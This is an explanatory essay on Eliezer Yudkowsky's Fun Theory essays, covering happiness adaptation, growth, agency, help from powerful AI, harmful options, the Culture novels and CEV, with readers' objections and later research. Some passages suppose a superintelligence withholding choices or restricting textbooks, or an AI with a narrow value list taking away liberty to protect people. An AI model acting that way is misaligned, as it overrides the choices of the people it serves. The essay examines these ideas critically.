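Yudkowsky took the reply seriously and imagined a brain that stores the intensity of pleasure as a number in a common computer format. With 64 bits, the number can reach about 10³⁰⁸, enough for nearly 7,500 years of 10 per cent annual improvements. The format keeps only about 16 significant digits, so a pleasure of the original human size would eventually be too small to change the number. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether storing a larger number in a brain would make its owner feel better,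 though Yudkowsky thought that if it did, the problem of continued improvement would be solved.

He doubted that dense information is enough. He imagined a memory card listing the longest-running Turing machine for each number of states up to 10,000. He could sympathise with a mathematician who valued the card above the rest of the observable universe, but thought nobody could enjoy its contents without unlimited computing power. A commenter put the card's value close to zero for much the same reason.

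How long lives can keep improving depends a lot on how quickly Fun Space grows with the size of a mind. Yudkowsky thought it grew no faster than exponentially. If it does grow exponentially, and each added unit of brain doubles the value of a life, then a life can improve by 2 per cent a year with only one more unit every 35 years. Lives could then improve exponentially while brains grew linearly. But he had no new evidence for such rapid growth, so this is only a possibility.

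### Growing by a fixed amount

People could also grow by a fixed amount each year. A brain that added 2 per cent of its *original* size annually would be 381 times as large after 19,000 years, compared with 10⁵⁴ times on the exponential schedule. Yudkowsky thought that linear growth could continue until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology.

It would also leave room for children. If brains and population both grow linearly, their combined size grows as the square of time, while the resources reached by light-speed expansion grow as the cube. One commenter worked out how each person could have an unlimited number of children, spaced further and further apart, while the population grew only as the square of time. If brains also grew linearly, their combined size would then grow as the cube, as fast as the resources. Another commenter pointed out that, under current physics,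 the information that fits inside a sphere grows only with its surface area, because anything denser collapses into a black hole. If that limit is the one that matters, Yudkowsky's linear population growth just fits, but population growth as the square of time does not.

Other readers looked for ways to feel improvement without growing. One suggested letting happiness rise and fall at random, since people forget, and large enough swings would keep them from getting bored. Another compared happiness to the volume of a stereo, which someone could turn down too slowly to notice and then turn up in pleasant steps. A third wondered whether people could relive their happiest moment as if for the first time. These schemes could keep a mind of constant size happy for a very long time, but without any actual improvement.

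### Lasting consequences

Yudkowsky had already given a reason to object to the relived moment. In his essay of 6 January 2009, discussed in *[SEQ RERUN] Emotional Involvement*, he considered why video games matter less to people than real life. He had cried over games, but found saving a fictional world less powerful than significantly helping one real person. Once a player puts a game away, its events have no further effects. So he rejected a utopia of playing excellent video games forever, even if they were difficult, new and full of sensation, because life would become a series of disconnected episodes.

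Reliving a moment and then forgetting it would be an episode of this kind. Requiring lasting consequences therefore rules out one of the easiest ways around the growth limit. For events to affect the rest of a person's life, the person has to keep some trace of them, which takes up space. But a constant stream of new memories needs only linear growth, so lasting consequences don't require exponential growth unless the memories keep getting larger.

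A reader in the later discussion objected that solitaire and football have no more lasting consequences than video games do. Another replied that people often propose an eternity of simulated games as a utopia, but hardly anyone proposes an eternity of solitaire. The first reader was right that being played on a screen isn't what makes a game a problem. A commenter on the original essay found large online games more involving because their worlds persist after the player logs off. That supports Yudkowsky's principle but weakens his example, because a game can also have a lasting history, with friendships, rivalries and reputations.

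### Pleasant surprises

If improvements use up scarce resources, it matters how much people enjoy each one. In an essay of 15 January 2009, Yudkowsky criticised a computer game that showed players from the start every ability they could later acquire. They got all the good news at once, then spent a long time comparing their weak characters with what they might become. He expected a surprise gift to have more impact than one announced long in advance, though he knew of no experiment that showed this.

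He then compared two worlds in which people gain new abilities as they age. In one, everybody knows what is coming, while in the other, older people refuse to discuss certain parts of growing up. The second world seemed more alive to him because he would want to live to find out what happened next. He concluded that people need "a justified expectation of pleasant surprises". Their hope can be vague, but they need good grounds for it, ideally a history of pleasant surprises at irregular intervals.

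Many readers preferred the first world. Several who designed games said that players regret irreversible choices they make without knowing the options. One compared it to attending university without being allowed to see the graduation requirements. Others felt that older people who kept such secrets would be taking away their control. A reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises* thought research had shown that people get more total enjoyment from a holiday if they plan it in advance, which would make anticipation itself a source of pleasure.

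Yudkowsky replied that the game was at fault for having so many irreversible choices and so few ways to succeed. If players could reach their goals by several routes, they wouldn't need to see the whole map. This answers the designers' objection but not the one about control, because a person might want to know what lies ahead even if no choice depends on it. As a compromise, one commenter suggested letting people see only one or two levels ahead. That would keep some anticipation, planning and surprise, although readers who dislike any secrecy would still object.

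### How far people adapt

The demand for constant improvement is much weaker if people don't get used to everything. Yudkowsky relied on a study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) compared 22 people who had won large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the people who had not won, and took less pleasure in ordinary events.

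The study was small, and nobody had measured the participants' happiness before their win or accident. It also showed less adaptation than people often suppose. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from its data that the paralysed group was about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, a gap psychologists usually consider large. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) Yudkowsky mentioned the gap, but stressed that the accident victims had adjusted far more than they expected to.

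He also cited evidence for a *set point*, the level of happiness each person tends to return to, and reported that genes might explain up to 80 per cent of the variation in happiness. The 80 per cent figure appears in *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996), in which Lykken and Tellegen studied several thousand middle-aged twins. They associated 44 to 52 per cent of the variation in well-being at one time with genetic differences. They retested smaller groups after 4.5 and 10 years, and estimated that the heritability of the *stable* part of well-being approached 80 per cent. Heritability describes differences between people in a particular population. It doesn't mean that 80 per cent of one person's happiness is unaffected by circumstances, and a change that made everyone happier could leave heritability the same.

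Larger studies that followed people over time found that people do adapt, but often incompletely. Diener and colleagues reported that 24 per cent of people in a 17-year German study changed significantly in life satisfaction between the first five years and the last five. On average, people returned to their earlier level within a few years of marrying. Widowed people took about eight years to regain most of the satisfaction they had lost, and people who divorced or lost their jobs showed lasting changes. In two national studies that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, those with the most severe disabilities ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction, with little sign of recovery.

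Researchers disagree about how long the effects of particular events last. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* (2019) describes the effects of divorce, childbirth and changing jobs as usually gone within a year, but *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) lists marriage and unemployment among the events with lasting effects. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* (2020) gives figures from studies over time: a gain of about 5 per cent for marriage and 0.5 per cent for a lottery win, and a loss of 8 per cent for unemployment and 12 per cent for the death of a spouse. If these figures are right, the treadmill describes sudden wealth better than bereavement.

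Comparisons between countries are more direct evidence about whether happiness requires growth. If people adapted completely to their circumstances, a country's happiness would depend on how fast it was getting richer, not on how rich it already was. Diener and colleagues found instead that the level of wealth strongly predicted happiness, while the effects of changes in wealth varied from study to study. They also found that most people return to a level of happiness above neutral. In one large international survey, 80 per cent of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides wealth, and no survey covers a thousand-year life. Still, this evidence suggests that people can be happy at a good, steady level without a fixed percentage of improvement every year.

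### Environments before minds

A more direct solution would be to change human nature so that people never get used to good things. Yudkowsky hesitated to do this because his usual rule was to consider changing the environment before changing minds. People who change their desires also change what they will do later, so a mistake could shape the whole future. Removing an emotion without replacing it may also leave a simpler mind in a less engaging world. Even so, he thought people would eventually need new emotions. In a safe world nobody would be starving or running from tigers, so nothing would provoke the strong feelings that go with such events.

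He proposed first deciding what the major events of a future life should be, then attaching emotions to them in proportion to their long-term effects. He suggested that one such event might be creating a child. Office work today may matter a great deal to workers' survival but arouses little passion, and he wanted future people to change either the work or how they feel about it. He warned against starting with whatever is easy or common and making people enjoy it. He thought anyone who did that might as well replace whole brains with pleasure centres. His method requires people to judge which events deserve strong feelings before they have those feelings, and he mostly declined to guess what the events would be.

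He had two worries about removing the treadmill. Good events may owe part of their quality to the contrast with less good ones, and habituation seemed to him very close to boredom, which he wanted to keep. A commenter distinguished boredom, which is getting tired of reading the same book every day, from habituation, which is getting a new book every day and no longer being delighted. On this view, people could stop habituating to good events and still want new books.

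Yudkowsky made an exception for the genetic set point. He said that if people always drift back to an inherited level of happiness, so that better surroundings have little effect, they should "Delete it without a qualm". The exception fits his rule of trying environments first, because there is no point in trying them if they can't help. But the later studies show that they can, which removes his reason. There may be other reasons to raise the set point, such as fairness to people born with a low one, but not everyone would want the change. One commenter said a low baseline made them create things and think of interesting ideas, and regarded it as part of who they were.

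Raising the set point would not stop the treadmill, either. A person who starts out happier can still get used to a new car and may still want next year to be better than this one. Ending habituation to good events would reduce the growth people need, and so lengthen their lives, far more than raising the set point would, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to make that change.

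## Agency: help, stable rules, options and stronger minds

A capable enough machine could bring people a new problem every morning, match it to their skill, and make each year a little better than the last. Their lives would contain novelty, challenge and growth, but the machine would have planned them. Yudkowsky wanted people to plan their own lives. He was defending *agency*, the degree to which what happens to a person depends on that person's own choices.

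### Living by one's own strength

In *Living By Your Own Strength*, an essay of 22 December 2008, Yudkowsky compared hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, with modern people, who depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepted that civilisation can't currently do without specialists, but thought people with power to spare could use it to build strengths of their own. In *31 Laws of Fun* he advised writers to ask what the inhabitants of a utopia could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build. He also wanted the inhabitants to grow stronger over time, until they seemed more formidable than people today.

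In a later discussion, one reader pointed out that hunter-gatherers divided up their work too. Another asked whether anyone would rather make their own tools than buy them from an expert and get on with what they wanted to do. A violinist who had to build her own violins, for example, would have less time to play. Yudkowsky asks only that people understand how to build their tools, but even this excludes most of what people use. His condition is most convincing for the activities at the centre of a person's life. The violinist would lose much more by having a machine move her fingers than by buying her instrument.

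### Help that is too strong or too reliable

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes help as steering another person's future in roughly the direction that person wants. Human helpers can't foresee everything, so they leave plenty for the other person to steer, but a far more intelligent helper might leave nothing.

Yudkowsky saw two dangers in helping people. Help can be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on what the person does. People can also expect help so confidently that they stop trying, as some children of rich parents do. A child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund still has plenty to do, but may lack a strong enough reason to do it. Yudkowsky added that not every such child turns out this way, so temperament matters as well as money.

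A helper could try to avoid the second danger by falsely promising never to step in, then doing so when things went badly. Yudkowsky joked that this hadn't worked very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he rejected the idea because he wanted to steer his own life, not merely believe that he was.

Yudkowsky valued a real race over an implanted memory of one for the same reason. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord found "fun" a strange name for a theory of the good life in which ordinary fun isn't what matters. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was about what *should* be fun. If he is right, asking people how they feel isn't enough to find out how much agency they have.

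### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky uses an example about money to show how help can be too strong. A very powerful AI has the goal of a person ending up with at least $1,000,000, and predicts that they will earn $999,750. It gives them $250 and leaves. The person earns the predicted amount and ends up with exactly $1,000,000. A second AI gives the person $1,000,000 whatever they earn, so they end up with $1,999,750.

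The first AI seems to have interfered less, since the person earned 99.975 per cent of the money. Yudkowsky thinks it interfered more. If the person had been going to do nothing, the first AI would have predicted that and given them the whole million. Writing *e* for the person's earnings, the totals are:

First AI: total = 1,000,000 if e is below 1,000,000, and e otherwise

Second AI: total = e + 1,000,000

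| Earnings | Total with the first AI | Total with the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The first total stays flat until the person earns a million dollars, while the second rises by a dollar for every dollar they earn. Yudkowsky doesn't compare this with taxation, but under the first AI each extra dollar of earnings reduces the gift by a dollar, which has the same effect as a marginal tax rate of 100 per cent on everything up to a million. (A marginal tax rate is the share a person loses of the next dollar they earn.) Under the second AI the rate is zero. The second gift is 4,000 times as large, but the person still controls how much more than a million they end up with.

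One could reply that once the first AI has handed over its $250 and gone, the person will have only $250 if they stop working. From then on the total is e + 250, which also rises dollar for dollar with earnings. Both descriptions give a total of $1,000,000 for someone who earns $999,750. They differ only in what would have happened if that person had earned less.

Yudkowsky answers that an accurate predictor would have given a different person a different gift. He compares this with *Newcomb's problem*, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects someone to take that box alone and leave a smaller sum behind. He would take only the closed box, because he treats his decision as one the predictor has already responded to. By the same reasoning, deciding not to work would have led the first AI to give him a million dollars.

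This makes the value of help seem to depend on how the helper reasoned. Suppose the second AI gave its $1,000,000 because it had calculated that the person would then have exactly $1,999,750, the total the AI wanted. The gift and the total are the same as before, but Yudkowsky would now say that the AI had constrained the person more. He admitted that this view was odd for someone who often cared only about what works, as he did with curing cancer. But he did care whether he had earned his money or received it from an AI, and he thought a helpful AI should respect that preference.

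One commenter put it more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less, whatever was going on inside it. This removes much of the oddness, because people could in principle check an AI's policy, for example by seeing how it treats many people with different earnings. It also explains why less accurate help is less intrusive. If the first AI could predict earnings only to the nearest $100,000, it would give $300,000 to anyone it expected to earn about $700,000. That person would end up with between $950,000 and $1,050,000, so they would control only the last $100,000.

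Another commenter objected that the person's choices still make a big difference under the first AI, because one choice leads to a life of work and the other to a life of idleness. That is true, and it shows that agency is always over something in particular. An AI that fixes a person's bank balance takes away one kind of control. If it also set their friendships, health and reputation to predetermined levels, they would have little control left.

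The second AI solves only one of Yudkowsky's two problems. Its million dollars work like a trust fund, so the person may stop trying. Evidence from lotteries suggests that this effect is real but usually modest. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or $1,100 for every $100,000 won. The effect may be larger for people with a superintelligence to look after them, since few of these winners could have lived on their prizes for ever.

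### A world with stable rules

Yudkowsky took his solution from law, where courts follow precedent mainly to be predictable. This surprised him, because he had assumed that they did it out of respect for the past, much like the idea he had resented at his Orthodox Jewish school that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones. Engineers don't bind themselves to old designs, and he saw no reason for judges to bind themselves to old decisions. But people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the courts will treat them. The law gives people a predictable setting in which to improve their own lives, so it doesn't have to make the world perfect.

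He made the same point by contrasting gods with gravity. If anything resembled a god, people would pray to it for special treatment. Gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, so people don't ask it for exceptions but learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules and otherwise leave them alone. Like the rules he had sketched in 2004 for his "Nice Place to Live", these would be stable and simple enough for people to plan around. He didn't claim that this was the best possible help, only that any alternative should be at least as good.

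Some readers recognised the idea from politics. One noted that the economist Friedrich Hayek had long before argued for predictable law that treats everyone equally. Another preferred fixed rules for unemployment benefit to an official deciding how much each person deserves, or how much would be good for them. A third proposed an unconditional income for all, which works like the second AI's gift because people keep whatever else they earn.

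Fixed rules don't protect agency if the AI chooses them by predicting their effect on each person. It could foresee how every life would turn out under each possible set of rules, then pick the set that gave people the lives it had chosen for them. To avoid this, the AI would have to ignore much of what it could work out about individuals. Another reader wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that an AI had devised. No set of rules, however general, would meet that demand if people had no say in choosing it.

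The most detailed objection was that rules producing the improvements people want would not be as simple as gravity. A commenter argued that such rules would depend on complicated human ideas, and that applying them might take something like intelligence. People would then be living under an alien mind after all, and it might be better to give that mind a humanlike face so that they could at least understand it.

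Yudkowsky replied that rules only have to be simple *for humans*. Judges think in complicated ways, but other people can predict them by thinking in the same ways. Most people find a judge easier to predict than an electromagnetic field, even though the field's equations are far shorter than any description of a judge's brain. Another commenter added that people need to understand the rules but not the process that produced them.

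This shows that understandable rules are possible, but they may still be hard to apply. A child could understand a rule that nobody can die by falling. But someone might jump on purpose, or agree to a dangerous climb because the danger is real, and the rule would then need exceptions for consent. Something would have to judge whether a person had consented, whereas gravity works without any such judgment. One reader observed of legal systems that plain language leaves some cases ambiguous, while precise language is hard for ordinary people to follow.

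Yudkowsky thought modern law nearly fails his test, since nobody can know all of it. He proposed that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, that would allow about seven million words. This is far more than anyone could keep in mind while making plans, so his limit may be too generous.

### When more options make things worse

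People still need choices under stable rules, but extra options can leave them worse off. An ideally rational agent loses nothing by gaining an option it knows is worse, because it can ignore it. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons why humans can lose. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains, and someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may feel the other thirteen as losses. Extra options can also make a good choice look worse by comparison. A luxury car that looks excellent beside an ordinary one looks slow beside a Ferrari and wasteful beside a Prius.

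Another of his reasons has held up badly. He recalled an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests, as if self-control used up energy. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested the general idea with a different task in 23 laboratories and found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations.

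The best-known evidence that large menus put people off comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a shop. When it held 24 jams, 3 per cent of the shoppers who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent when it held 6. But later experiments often failed to find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, larger menus made outcomes worse by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The results varied a lot, though, with larger menus doing harm in some experiments and good in others.

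Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) explained part of this variation in *Choice Overload*, using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that large menus are more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the decision itself is difficult (because time is short, for example), when people don't know what they like, and when they want to choose with as little effort as possible. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect of menu size.

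These results fit Yudkowsky's cautiously worded law that more options do not always help, but they don't support short menus as a general policy. Someone who knows what they like may do better with fourteen desserts than with two, and better labels may help an uncertain person as much as fewer choices would. One of Yudkowsky's commenters coped with large menus by letting salespeople choose.

The experiments also don't test Yudkowsky's most original example, an imagined computer game with a corridor that leads past all the enemies to the goal and supplies every reward along the way. Because players can always see the corridor, even those who never use it know that each fight is unnecessary, and he expected the game to be less fun for them. Readers described something similar in real games. One played Skyrim on a hard setting and felt tempted to lower the difficulty after every tough battle.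 Another said that the ventilation shafts in Deus Ex: Human Revolution let players get around almost every obstacle, which undermined an otherwise well-designed game. Eating jam isn't a challenge that an easier route could spoil, so studies of shopping provide little evidence about whether shortcuts spoil challenges.

### Dangerous offers

Some options harm the people who take them. *Devil's Offers*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, whose society forbids no peaceful activity. Superintelligent machines called Sophotechs will provide almost anything a person asks for, including changes to that person's brain. A father warns his son that an adult can destroy his own judgment or free will in one rash moment, and that nobody is then allowed to cure him by force.

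Yudkowsky thought that such a world demands perfect self-control throughout a person's life. This is harder to achieve in a very long life. Someone with a one in 1,000 chance each year of giving in to a fatal temptation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years (0.999^1000), and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

His remedy was to make dangerous things difficult to get without forbidding them outright. A person who wanted to rewire their own pleasure centres would have to study neuroscience and build the instruments. For the most dangerous acts, people would have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, and the authorities might even ban certain textbooks. Yudkowsky hoped that by the time people were clever enough to injure themselves in these ways, they would be clever enough not to. Again he compared the arrangement to gravity, which makes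 it hard to get into space but doesn't stop people building a spaceship.

Yudkowsky once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many options and do as they asked. He later thought he had believed this because it was easy to sell, since people feel safer when they imagine being in control. An acquaintance of his, for example, drove across the country because he was afraid of flying, although flying is safer. Yudkowsky had become willing to let such a superintelligence withhold certain choices.

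This is in tension with his case for agency. A reader of *Harmful Options* asked who people should trust to remove their choices, and whether that person would be justified in doing so without their trust. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't agreed to trust them. He made an exception for parents and children, and suggested that the answer might be different for minds far beyond human ones. But a superintelligence that decides which textbooks people may read has great influence over what they become. A general rule that dangerous technology is hard to build would interfere less than a machine that judged each person's readiness, for the same reason that the flat million interfered less than the $250.

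A commenter pointed out another remedy in Wright's novel. People can sign a contract that appoints someone to keep them away from a particular temptation, by force if necessary. Many people won't recognise their weaknesses in time to sign one. But those who do are protected by their own decision, and others remain free to take the risk.

### Minds that leave people nothing to do

A stronger mind could follow stable rules, offer no dangerous temptations, and still make people feel unnecessary. Yudkowsky's example is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes it as a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species that has existed for about nine thousand years. It has abolished poverty and disease. Its people usually live in perfect health for around four hundred years and have glands that release pleasant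 drugs on demand. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the large ships and habitats. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) name Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among those who have declared a preference for the novels.

Yudkowsky regarded the Culture as the fictional utopia to beat. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he complained that its people spend their time on elaborate games with no lasting consequences, ask a Mind whenever they want something, and don't become more intelligent as they age. But he objected mainly to the presence of the Minds, who he thought had taken over the role of main character, even if they never meddled. He compared them to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, whom four children supposedly help to save Narnia, though he could have done it without them.

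Banks gives the Culture's people a purpose by having them help less advanced civilisations, and one of his novels calls these good works the only justification for their easy lives. Yudkowsky found this unstable because there will eventually be no one left to rescue, and in the meantime the Minds could do the rescuing faster. Good works can't make life in the Culture worth living if it isn't worth living for its own sake.

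Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without the Minds, and thought that most would prefer it. He answered the objection that the Minds make the rest possible by saying that they would then be a necessary evil. He didn't want to ban minds greater than human ones. He hoped that existing people would grow into such minds at a pace that suited them, and that people created later might start out as Minds or have emotions that let them live happily beside one. But he wanted the first superintelligence to have no consciousness, if possible, because creating a new kind of conscious being can't be undone, and people alive today should have a chance to decide what kinds of minds will share their future.

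One commenter objected that if people are allowed to grow into Minds, someone among six billion will want to do it immediately, and will overshadow everyone else just as a machine would. To prevent this, society would have to hold some people back because others aren't ready for them. Yudkowsky's demand that people grow stronger then conflicts with his demand that nobody live in a stronger mind's shadow. A general speed limit on growth would be the kind of stable rule he favoured, but it would frustrate the people who most wanted to live by their own strength.

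Other readers defended the Minds. One thought humans need them for protection against people who would seize power. Another thought the Minds were hardly better off than the humans, since nobody in the Culture has much to do. Banks disagreed with both complaints about the quality of life there. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) quotes an interview in which he said he would absolutely live in the Culture and called it "my secular heaven". He added that he hadn't asked anyone else about their utopia.

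Yudkowsky asks readers what they would prefer but offers no survey either. Many people play chess although computers have long been better at it, so being outclassed in one activity doesn't always spoil it. His objection is more plausible when a stronger mind could do everything, including the work that makes a person useful to others. Even then, the objection depends on human emotions, and he allows that future people might have different ones.

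### The size of a community

Other humans can also leave a person with little influence. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky argues that people evolved in small bands and now live in societies too large for them. An employee of a large company may never meet whoever made the rules. A citizen can't talk a president out of a bad decision, though people argue about politics as passionately as if they could. Hunter-gatherers could speak to their leader, and if that failed they could leave with a few friends and gather food elsewhere. Leaving is harder now because people depend on expensive equipment and many contacts and contracts. The philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of voluntary communities is one proposal for making leaving easier.

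The essay takes its title from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with typical group size across 36 groups of related primate species. Relative neocortex size accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size. Extending this relationship to humans gave a group size of 148, with a likely range of 100 to 230. "Dunbar's number" is usually rounded to 150. Supposed evidence for it comes from Hutterite farming communities, which had a rule of splitting at that size because peer pressure no longer worked.

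Yudkowsky already thought that a literal reading of Dunbar's number, 150, was "more or less bogus". He noted that hunter-gatherer bands usually have 30 to 50 members and that groups of World of Warcraft players are most closely connected at about 50. Dunbar had calculated that primates in groups of 150 would spend 43 per cent of their time grooming, and took 150 to be an upper limit for groups with strong reasons to stay together.

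The statistical case has since weakened. In *'Dunbar's Number' Deconstructed* (2021), Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated the calculation with more data and newer methods. Their estimates of average human group size ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method. One 95 per cent interval ran from 4 to 520 and another from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size in this way.

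The evidence from human societies is also hard to interpret. *Dunbar's Number* (2025), a review of Dunbar's work, notes that he acknowledged how hard it is to draw conclusions about prehistoric people from present-day hunter-gatherers. Dunbar (2012), in *Networking Past and Present*, describes social circles of 5 close friends, then 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 people, each about three times the size of the one inside it. If people live in all of these circles at once, there is no single size to which a good society should return, and a large country could contain as many small groups as its people want.

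Yudkowsky's point about control doesn't depend on the figure of 150. Each person in a group of 50 can talk to everyone who makes the rules, which no one could do in a country of 50 million, whatever their brain size. But small groups can restrict people too, and they can have tyrants. One reader answered that migration shows what people really prefer. Another replied that some immigrants to Canada had been miserable for a while because they had lost their social position, even though they earned more.

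Yudkowsky worried about status as well as power. He cited a survey in which Harvard students would rather earn $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000. He thought it was easier to be the best at something important in a small community, and that people in a large one have to invent ever narrower specialities to stand out. He called a speciality *natural* if it would exist even without a crowd of competitors. There must be far more than 50 natural specialities in the modern world, but far fewer than there are people. If there were a million of them and eight billion people, at most one person in 8,000 could be the best at one. Everyone else could be the best only at invented specialities, like playing tennis with a football.

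He hoped this could improve as minds grew. Smarter people could keep track of more relationships and open up new fields, so the best size for a community would increase. If that size increased faster than the population, everyone might one day belong to a single real community. One reader asked how a future of ever-increasing specialisation could be reconciled with living by one's own strength. The two ideas are in tension, because in a society with a million specialities, each person would have a better chance of excelling at one but would rely on other people's strength for nearly everything else.

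## What the theory was for, and who may revise it

Yudkowsky's conditions sometimes conflict, as specialisation does with self-reliance, and people may one day want to drop some of them. How firmly the conditions should bind those people depends partly on what Yudkowsky wanted them for.

### Four purposes

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for his project in *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* (2009). His guide to the series, which LessWrong Wiki reproduces, splits one of them in two.

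Yudkowsky wanted to keep people motivated, because fewer people will work towards a future worth having if nobody can picture one. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined superintelligences keeping humans as pets, and Yudkowsky didn't blame him for failing to make this sound attractive, because utopias are hard to construct. Yudkowsky also warned against living in daydreams. He advised people to think vaguely about the future's hopes and specifically about the past's horrors, and to spend most of their time in the present.

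Yudkowsky also wanted to answer the charge that a very long life would be boring. Leon Kass and other members of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics had argued against extending lives. The novelist Susan Ertz had remarked that millions of people long for immortality but don't know what to do on a rainy Sunday afternoon. Philosophers had already found flaws in such arguments, but he wanted a counterexample.

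A further purpose was to answer *theodicy*, the attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits evil. Critics of theodicy say that such a God would have made a better world, but their argument is weaker if the only better world they can describe is a sterile one like Wells's. Yudkowsky thought they only needed to identify clear improvements, not the best possible world. One such improvement would be to prevent people from losing both legs when another driver crashes into them, since that injury does nothing for their self-reliance. One reader replied that Eden needed its forbidden fruit, since obedience means nothing if people can't disobey. Another answered that an Eden people could return to would be better than one they could leave only once.

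Finally, Yudkowsky wanted to show that human value has many parts. People who imagine a nonhuman future tend to remove a few obviously human details, such as enjoying peanut butter, but assume that the minds in it will still get bored, appreciate beauty and enjoy finishing a task. Yudkowsky argued that these traits are just as human, and that people who overlook this will see no need to give an AI human values. A commenter objected that other advanced products of evolution would probably share these traits, and that a machine devoted to paperclips matters only if somebody replaces evolution with a control system of their own. But building a superintelligence could be such a replacement.

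None of these purposes requires the conditions to bind anyone or the list to be complete. One description of an interesting long life is enough to answer Ertz, and one clear improvement is enough to answer the defender of evil. The conditions' authority matters only when somebody has to use them to make a decision.

### Whether to build the conditions into an AI

The guide ends by calling for AIs with "precisely chosen goal systems". Yudkowsky had argued against the kind of design this phrase could suggest, a machine instructed to supply everyone with novelty and challenge, in the 2004 paper that proposed CEV. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

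Yudkowsky criticised people who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles, which he called Ten Commandments. He imagined human values as a sum, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, with one term for each drive. A programmer who copied ten terms perfectly would still leave out 235. A powerful AI would then sacrifice any amount of those for a small gain in the ten, for example by taking away people's liberty to protect them from harm. A list of a few dozen conditions for a good life would leave out fewer terms, but the AI would still sacrifice the missing ones.

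Around 2006 he made a related point about programming an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system. The programmer would commit the AI to one means of achieving a good society, and the AI could not reconsider it if the results were bad.

Yudkowsky took the same attitude to his own moral opinions. In one of his examples, an AI works out each infant's wishes separately. A six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult, so the AI might turn the child into something else. Yudkowsky thought this would be a terrible mistake, but if humanity disagreed on reflection, he wanted humanity to overrule him.

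But Yudkowsky didn't think builders could avoid the subject. Hanson had accused him of trying to take over the world, and on 15 December 2008, the day before the series began, Yudkowsky responded by asking what Hanson would do with unlimited power. He argued that doing nothing would leave sick people sick, and that Hanson would still be responsible for the consequences if he left the decision to others. Yudkowsky recalled that he had once wanted people to become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. When he imagined unlimited computing power, he saw that a mind could always be larger, so "as intelligent as possible" was no answer. He asked only then how fast people should grow if they want to live well.

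Three days after the series ended, Yudkowsky wrote in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a good future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals, so an AI should inherit both what people care about and how they change their minds. The conditions of Fun Theory describe part of this inheritance, but Yudkowsky did not mean them to replace it.

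### Reflection and the dilemma

Yudkowsky judges a condition by whether people would want it on reflection, for themselves and for others. He has no other standard, because he thinks the criteria for calling one future better than another exist only in human brains. LessWrong Wiki gives bloodlust as an example of something people might decide to remove from their values, using other values they already had.

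CEV uses the same standard but allows for much more reflection. In 2004 Yudkowsky distinguished three distances between a person and their extrapolated wishes. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. The Fun Theory essays mostly work at a short distance, since Yudkowsky asks readers to think for a few minutes and see whether they agree. CEV might extrapolate much further and reach a different answer.

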